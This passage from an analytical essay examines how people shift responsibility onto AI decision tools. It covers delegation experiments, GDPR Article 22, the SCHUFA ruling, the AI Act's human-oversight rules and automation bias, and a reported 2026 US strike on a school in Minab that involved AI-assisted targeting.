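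These participants told the agent what to do, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's participants involved a chatbot in making the transfer. Specifying a division in advance may remind people of what they consider fair, while letting a chatbot deliver a small payment may make it easier not to think about the recipient. This is a guess until someone runs both designs with the same participants. The conflicting results do mean that delegating to an AI doesn't reliably make people selfish.

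### Managers who delegate layoffs

Freisinger and Schneider (2021) studied a decision that managers face at work, whom to dismiss, in *Only a Coward hides behind AI?*. A version later appeared in the *European Management Journal*. Participants imagined that a site was closing and that they had to select the employees who would lose their jobs, either in their own role or while standing in for a sick colleague. They could leave the selection to an AI system trained to make rationally optimal decisions. According to *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*, a stol.it news report on the journal version, 58.5 percent of those in their own role were willing to do so, compared with 49.3 percent of the stand-ins.

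Both groups read about the same AI, so a belief in its competence cannot by itself explain the difference. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), a summary from Schneider's university in Austria, attributes the difference to the stand-ins' sense of responsibility towards others. The stand-ins may also have felt they had no right to give away a colleague's task, or perhaps they needed the AI less because a stand-in already has an excuse.

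Freisinger and Schneider also interviewed people, who, according to Hüholt and Szech, gave relief from responsibility as their main reason for delegating. The written answers in the donation study instead pointed to the machine's competence. A person who has to dismiss colleagues may be more willing to say that she wants to be spared the responsibility, and people are unlikely to think badly of her for it. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of their reasons.

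Of the people who imagined being dismissed, 36 percent accepted the AI's decisions, and some interviewees thought it fair and better than a manager at analysing large amounts of data. But 56 percent rejected its decisions as heartless and objected that an AI cannot take responsibility for the consequences. They expected a human to do that personally, so if a manager felt relieved of responsibility, her employees would be unlikely to agree.

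### Telling a convenient belief from a sincere one

Hüholt and Szech could make their test stricter by adding a group who learn that the AI is deciding about real donations for other people but who have no decision to make themselves. If this group rated the AI at about 2.8, like the people with a real choice, the university's apparent trust in the AI would explain the higher ratings. If they rated it at about 2.6, like the people with an imagined choice, the higher ratings would have to come from facing a real decision.

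Researchers could also have participants rate the AI before they learn that they will have to choose, then show them their rating next to the button that delegates. Haisley and Weber's dictators became less selfish when they were held to an opinion that they had formed before it could benefit them. Participants who would otherwise have raised their opinion of the AI at the last moment should delegate less, while those who sincerely trust it should delegate as often as before.

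Sincere believers in the machine's competence should also respond to bad news about it about as much as to good news, unlike people whose belief is self-serving. Slowness to change one's mind does not by itself show that a belief is self-serving. People in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* had no moral choice to justify, and they still moved only about half as far as the evidence warranted, though in the right direction.

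Suppose a caseworker thinks the fraud score is right 70 percent of the time, and a bad audit should lower her estimate to 60 while a good one should raise it to 80. With ordinary caution, she would move only about halfway, to 65 or 75. If she moves to 75 after a good audit but only to 69 after a bad one, she is protecting her opinion of the system. The belief is self-serving if she does this only while she has to decide families' cases, and a colleague with no such decisions to make adjusts by equal amounts after the same good and bad audits.

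People may also protect their opinions by avoiding information, though not always in the AI's favour. Hüholt's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments in which participants (393 and 492) saw an AI make a decision and could then open an explanation of it. Most did, but those who wanted to defend their existing attitudes were less likely to, especially when they disagreed with the AI's decision. They seem to have been protecting their own judgment from the AI. Someone protecting a convenient belief in the AI's competence would instead leave the explanation closed when the AI had decided as they wished.

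## 2018 to 2026: rules that require a human decision

People who imagined an AI system choosing them for dismissal mostly wanted a human to take personal responsibility for the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right close to that. It has applied since May 2018 and had a predecessor in a 1995 directive.

Under the text in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can still demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

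Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a benefits office's software stops a family's payments by itself, the article applies. If a caseworker has to click "confirm" first, then on a literal reading it doesn't, even if she confirms every case in two seconds. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidance that organisations cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

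Britain has since put a similar test into statute. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reports that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK, though Article 22 remains in force in the EU. It defines a solely automated decision under the new articles as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The new articles are more permissive than the EU's rule, since they allow most such decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

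### When a score counts as the decision

A bank in Germany refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, had supplied a poor rating. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the rating. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It said that it only informed its clients and that they made the decisions, yet the bank could point to the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

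A court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023 on whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. According to an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a number that one company sends to another is a decision at all.

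The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used the score. The law firm TLT explains that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" where the score was poor. The Court held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to give an explanation and the bank would be unable to. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the individual never invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

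The judgment matters for responsibility shifting because the Court attributed the decision to the company that produced the score rather than to the person who signed. A loan officer who always follows the score has little influence on the outcome. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would have been a harder case, because the score only selected parents for scrutiny and a harsh reading of the law then determined what happened to them.

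"Strongly" is vague, and an agreement rate does little to clarify it. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 applications with poor scores and approves 20. The scores changed five of her decisions if she would have approved 25 without seeing them, and 280 if she would have approved 300. The bank's records would show 20 approvals either way, so a regulator with only those records cannot tell whether she agreed with the scores or stopped using her own judgment.

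### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the machine. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit, policing and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this task must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

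1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output;
5. stop the system safely.

The Act calls the tendency in the second item "automation bias", the term Mosier and Skitka used for what students did in a simulated cockpit. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

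Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since training that explained the bias removed only part of it in Skitka's experiments. Adding a second person did not help, though her pairs worked together and the Act's separate confirmations might do better. *Article 14* also doesn't specify how to establish that an overseer is sufficiently aware. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "truly effective", or when overseers recognise the bias in themselves, is an unsolved problem, and predicts that compliance tests will be complex.

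Automation bias is only one reason people follow a score. A caseworker might think fraud unlikely but stop a family's payments because she could lose a promotion by overriding the score. More awareness of automation bias would not change her decision, because she isn't mistaken about the machine.

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect. The National Law Review reports that the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission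 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

The best-known case against such rules is Ben Green's 2022 paper "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

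Green argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence contradicts. People defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and override them when they shouldn't, and explanations don't reliably help. He concluded that by promising human oversight, a government can win acceptance for a faulty or controversial tool that the public might otherwise have rejected, without fixing the tool. When the tool does harm, the vendor and the agency can say that an official had the final word, which makes the official what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

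He proposes moving the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the justification was approved.

The first part of his argument has a good reply. Even an imperfect overseer may catch some errors, and a named official gives the person affected somebody to ask, which recipients of Robodebt letters lacked. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County show that overseers with access to the records can notice a wrong score. On this view, oversight fails when overseers lack time, information or power, and the answer is to provide those things.

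An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that among a thousand honest families, caseworkers without any tool would wrongly stop payments to 12, and a fraud model acting alone would wrongly stop payments to 20. If a hurried caseworker reviews the model's decisions and reverses 30 percent of its mistakes, 14 families wrongly lose their payments, which is fewer than with the model alone. But if the office would never have bought the model without the promise of oversight, the relevant comparison is with caseworkers who have no tool, and two more families wrongly lose their payments.

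Better conditions could reverse this. A caseworker who has the payslips on her screen, enough time to read them and no reason to fear overriding the model might catch 70 percent of its mistakes, which would leave six wrong decisions. In this example, the office does better with the model than without it only if she catches more than 40 percent. So people who favour oversight and people who accept Green's criticism can agree that a well-equipped overseer is valuable. They disagree about whether the office may assume that its caseworkers catch more than 40 percent or must measure this before using the model.

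Green's critics can also point out that his remedy relies on human judgment. The officials who write the justification may want the tool for its savings, and a public consultation can be perfunctory too. Still, people can challenge a written justification before anyone loses their income, whereas a family can contest a caseworker's decision only afterwards.

### Do overseers correct biased recommendations?

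Recent experiments mostly support Green's pessimism about what overseers do when left to themselves. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

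With the fair AI, the professionals' decisions showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. So an override can reject a fair recommendation as well as an unfair one, as the racial disparities in Virginia's sentencing suggested. In interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. Automation bias doesn't explain an overseer who knows that a recommendation may be unfair and follows it because she thinks her employer would want her to.

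In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations, using résumés of controlled quality and a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers set. People working alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, chose applicants of all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too in up to 90 percent of cases, sometimes even when they thought little of the AI's advice.

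This was a difficult test for the overseers. When two applicants are equally good, following the AI's choice looks harmless, so someone who reviews one application at a time may never see a clearly wrong decision. The discrimination appears only across many cases, and a manager who compared a year of results by race would find it quickly. The rules discussed so far put a person in each individual decision. The experiment is a good argument for also having someone check the totals, which is close to what Green recommends.

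Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13 percent more likely to pick applicants who didn't fit the stereotype. This result, like that of the pictures in the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, suggests that reminding people of a specific danger helps somewhat. By contrast, the AI's written rationales did not improve screening in the study by Lane and colleagues.

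Holding people accountable may also help. It reduced errors in Skitka's flight task, but it could encourage people to agree with the score in an office where that is the accepted standard.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press investigated the strike in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and Iranian state media give a total of 168. The building had been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago.

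American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

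The EU's oversight rules do not apply here, because the AI Act exempts military systems. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had announced his own rule in a video on 11 March, quoted by DefenseScoop: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. At a Pentagon briefing in April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

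Some of what went wrong before that final decision is known. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises an investigation for which Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility. Maven received the outdated entry, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

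Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected that. Relying on the AI in this way would be an error of omission of the kind Mosier and Skitka described.

CNN's sources said the databases did contain warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", two of the sources said, and approved the strikes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

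Both accounts may be true of different people. For example, analysts may have trusted the software and missed an error it didn't flag, while commanders in a hurry dismissed its warnings. But "over-reliance on AI" poorly describes a commander who saw a warning and went ahead, since he relied on the software too little, if anything. If CNN's sources are right, training him to be aware of automation bias would not have saved the school.

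NDTV reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and that the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to.

### Who said that a human decided

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He still thought the military had kept to Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how a model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. That seems right, although Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's assurances.

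Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

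Former military officials were quick to defend the AI, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites some of them. Futurism relays a New York Times report that officials regarded the bombing as "human error" whatever the inquiry found about AI. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

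None of these statements includes the human's name. Saying that a human decided clears the software and its makers, but the families don't learn whom to hold responsible while that person remains anonymous. It may not clear the institution. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The comparison suggests that blaming the AI would distract from a targeting system that was making such errors before AI had a large part in it.

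In June, President Trump denied more than that, saying of the strike, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

### What the inquiry has left open

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. Members of Congress said he submitted a first version of his report to Central Command in April. One American official told CNN the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. CNN's other sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, and that by early July nobody had ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released any findings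 by 26 November.

The fullest official account so far comes from a group of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. In September they found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports their conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes their finding that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The experts' findings are not binding.

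The public doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen or how long the review took. Dividing a day by 1,000 targets gives about 86 seconds for each, but planners had chosen the first day's targets beforehand, so this figure is a poor guide to the time available for review. It is also unclear what Claude contributed, if anything. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

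No one can yet say whether the military would have struck the school without AI. The wrong entry in the database was years old, and a planner with a paper list could have copied it. AI may have made people less likely to catch the error by shortening the time for checking, or by making them think the checking had been done. There is no evidence that anyone followed Maven's recommendation in order to have something to blame, and the discussion of who made the decision began only after the strike.

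Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Requiring an inquiry to be published by a fixed date would have done more to ensure such a check than another assurance about the final decision.

### What each rule leaves open to someone seeking cover

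Each of these rules closes off some excuses and leaves others available.

| Rule | What it requires | What someone seeking cover could still do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No significant decision by a machine alone, with three exceptions | Add a clerk who confirms the result |
| SCHUFA judgment | Treat a score as the decision if its recipient draws strongly on it | Depart from the score now and then, and call it one factor among many |
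| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A system that trained people can understand, monitor and override | Complete the training, then follow the score anyway |
| Central Command's and Anthropic's principle | A human makes the final decision | Approve a list that others have prepared, and cite the approval as proof of judgment |

The rules let the caseworker with the score of 82 override the system, but they do not make it safer for her to do so. If she keeps paying the family and they turn out to be cheating, she is still penalized for going against the system. None of the European provisions protects an overseer who departs from a recommendation in good faith. An office could make overriding safer by reviewing a random sample of the decisions in which staff agreed with the system, with the same scrutiny it gives to overrides. Staff could then no longer count on avoiding questions by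 following the score.

Article 14 may protect the director of the benefits office from blame more than it protects the caseworker. If a family complains, the director can produce the training records, the manual that describes automation bias and the screen with its override button. These show that the office complied and that the caseworker could have acted differently, but not that the caseworker had forty files that day. That defence would be harder to sustain if the office also had to record the number of files and the time spent on each.

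Of the four rules, the SCHUFA judgment is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because it depends on what happens to people with poor scores. But a loan officer can approve a few of them for show, and the court would have to decide how many are enough. A regulator could find out more by having officers assess a random sample of applications before they see the score, then comparing those assessments with their final decisions. The officers would know they were being tested and might take more care than usual, so the sample would probably show the best they can do.
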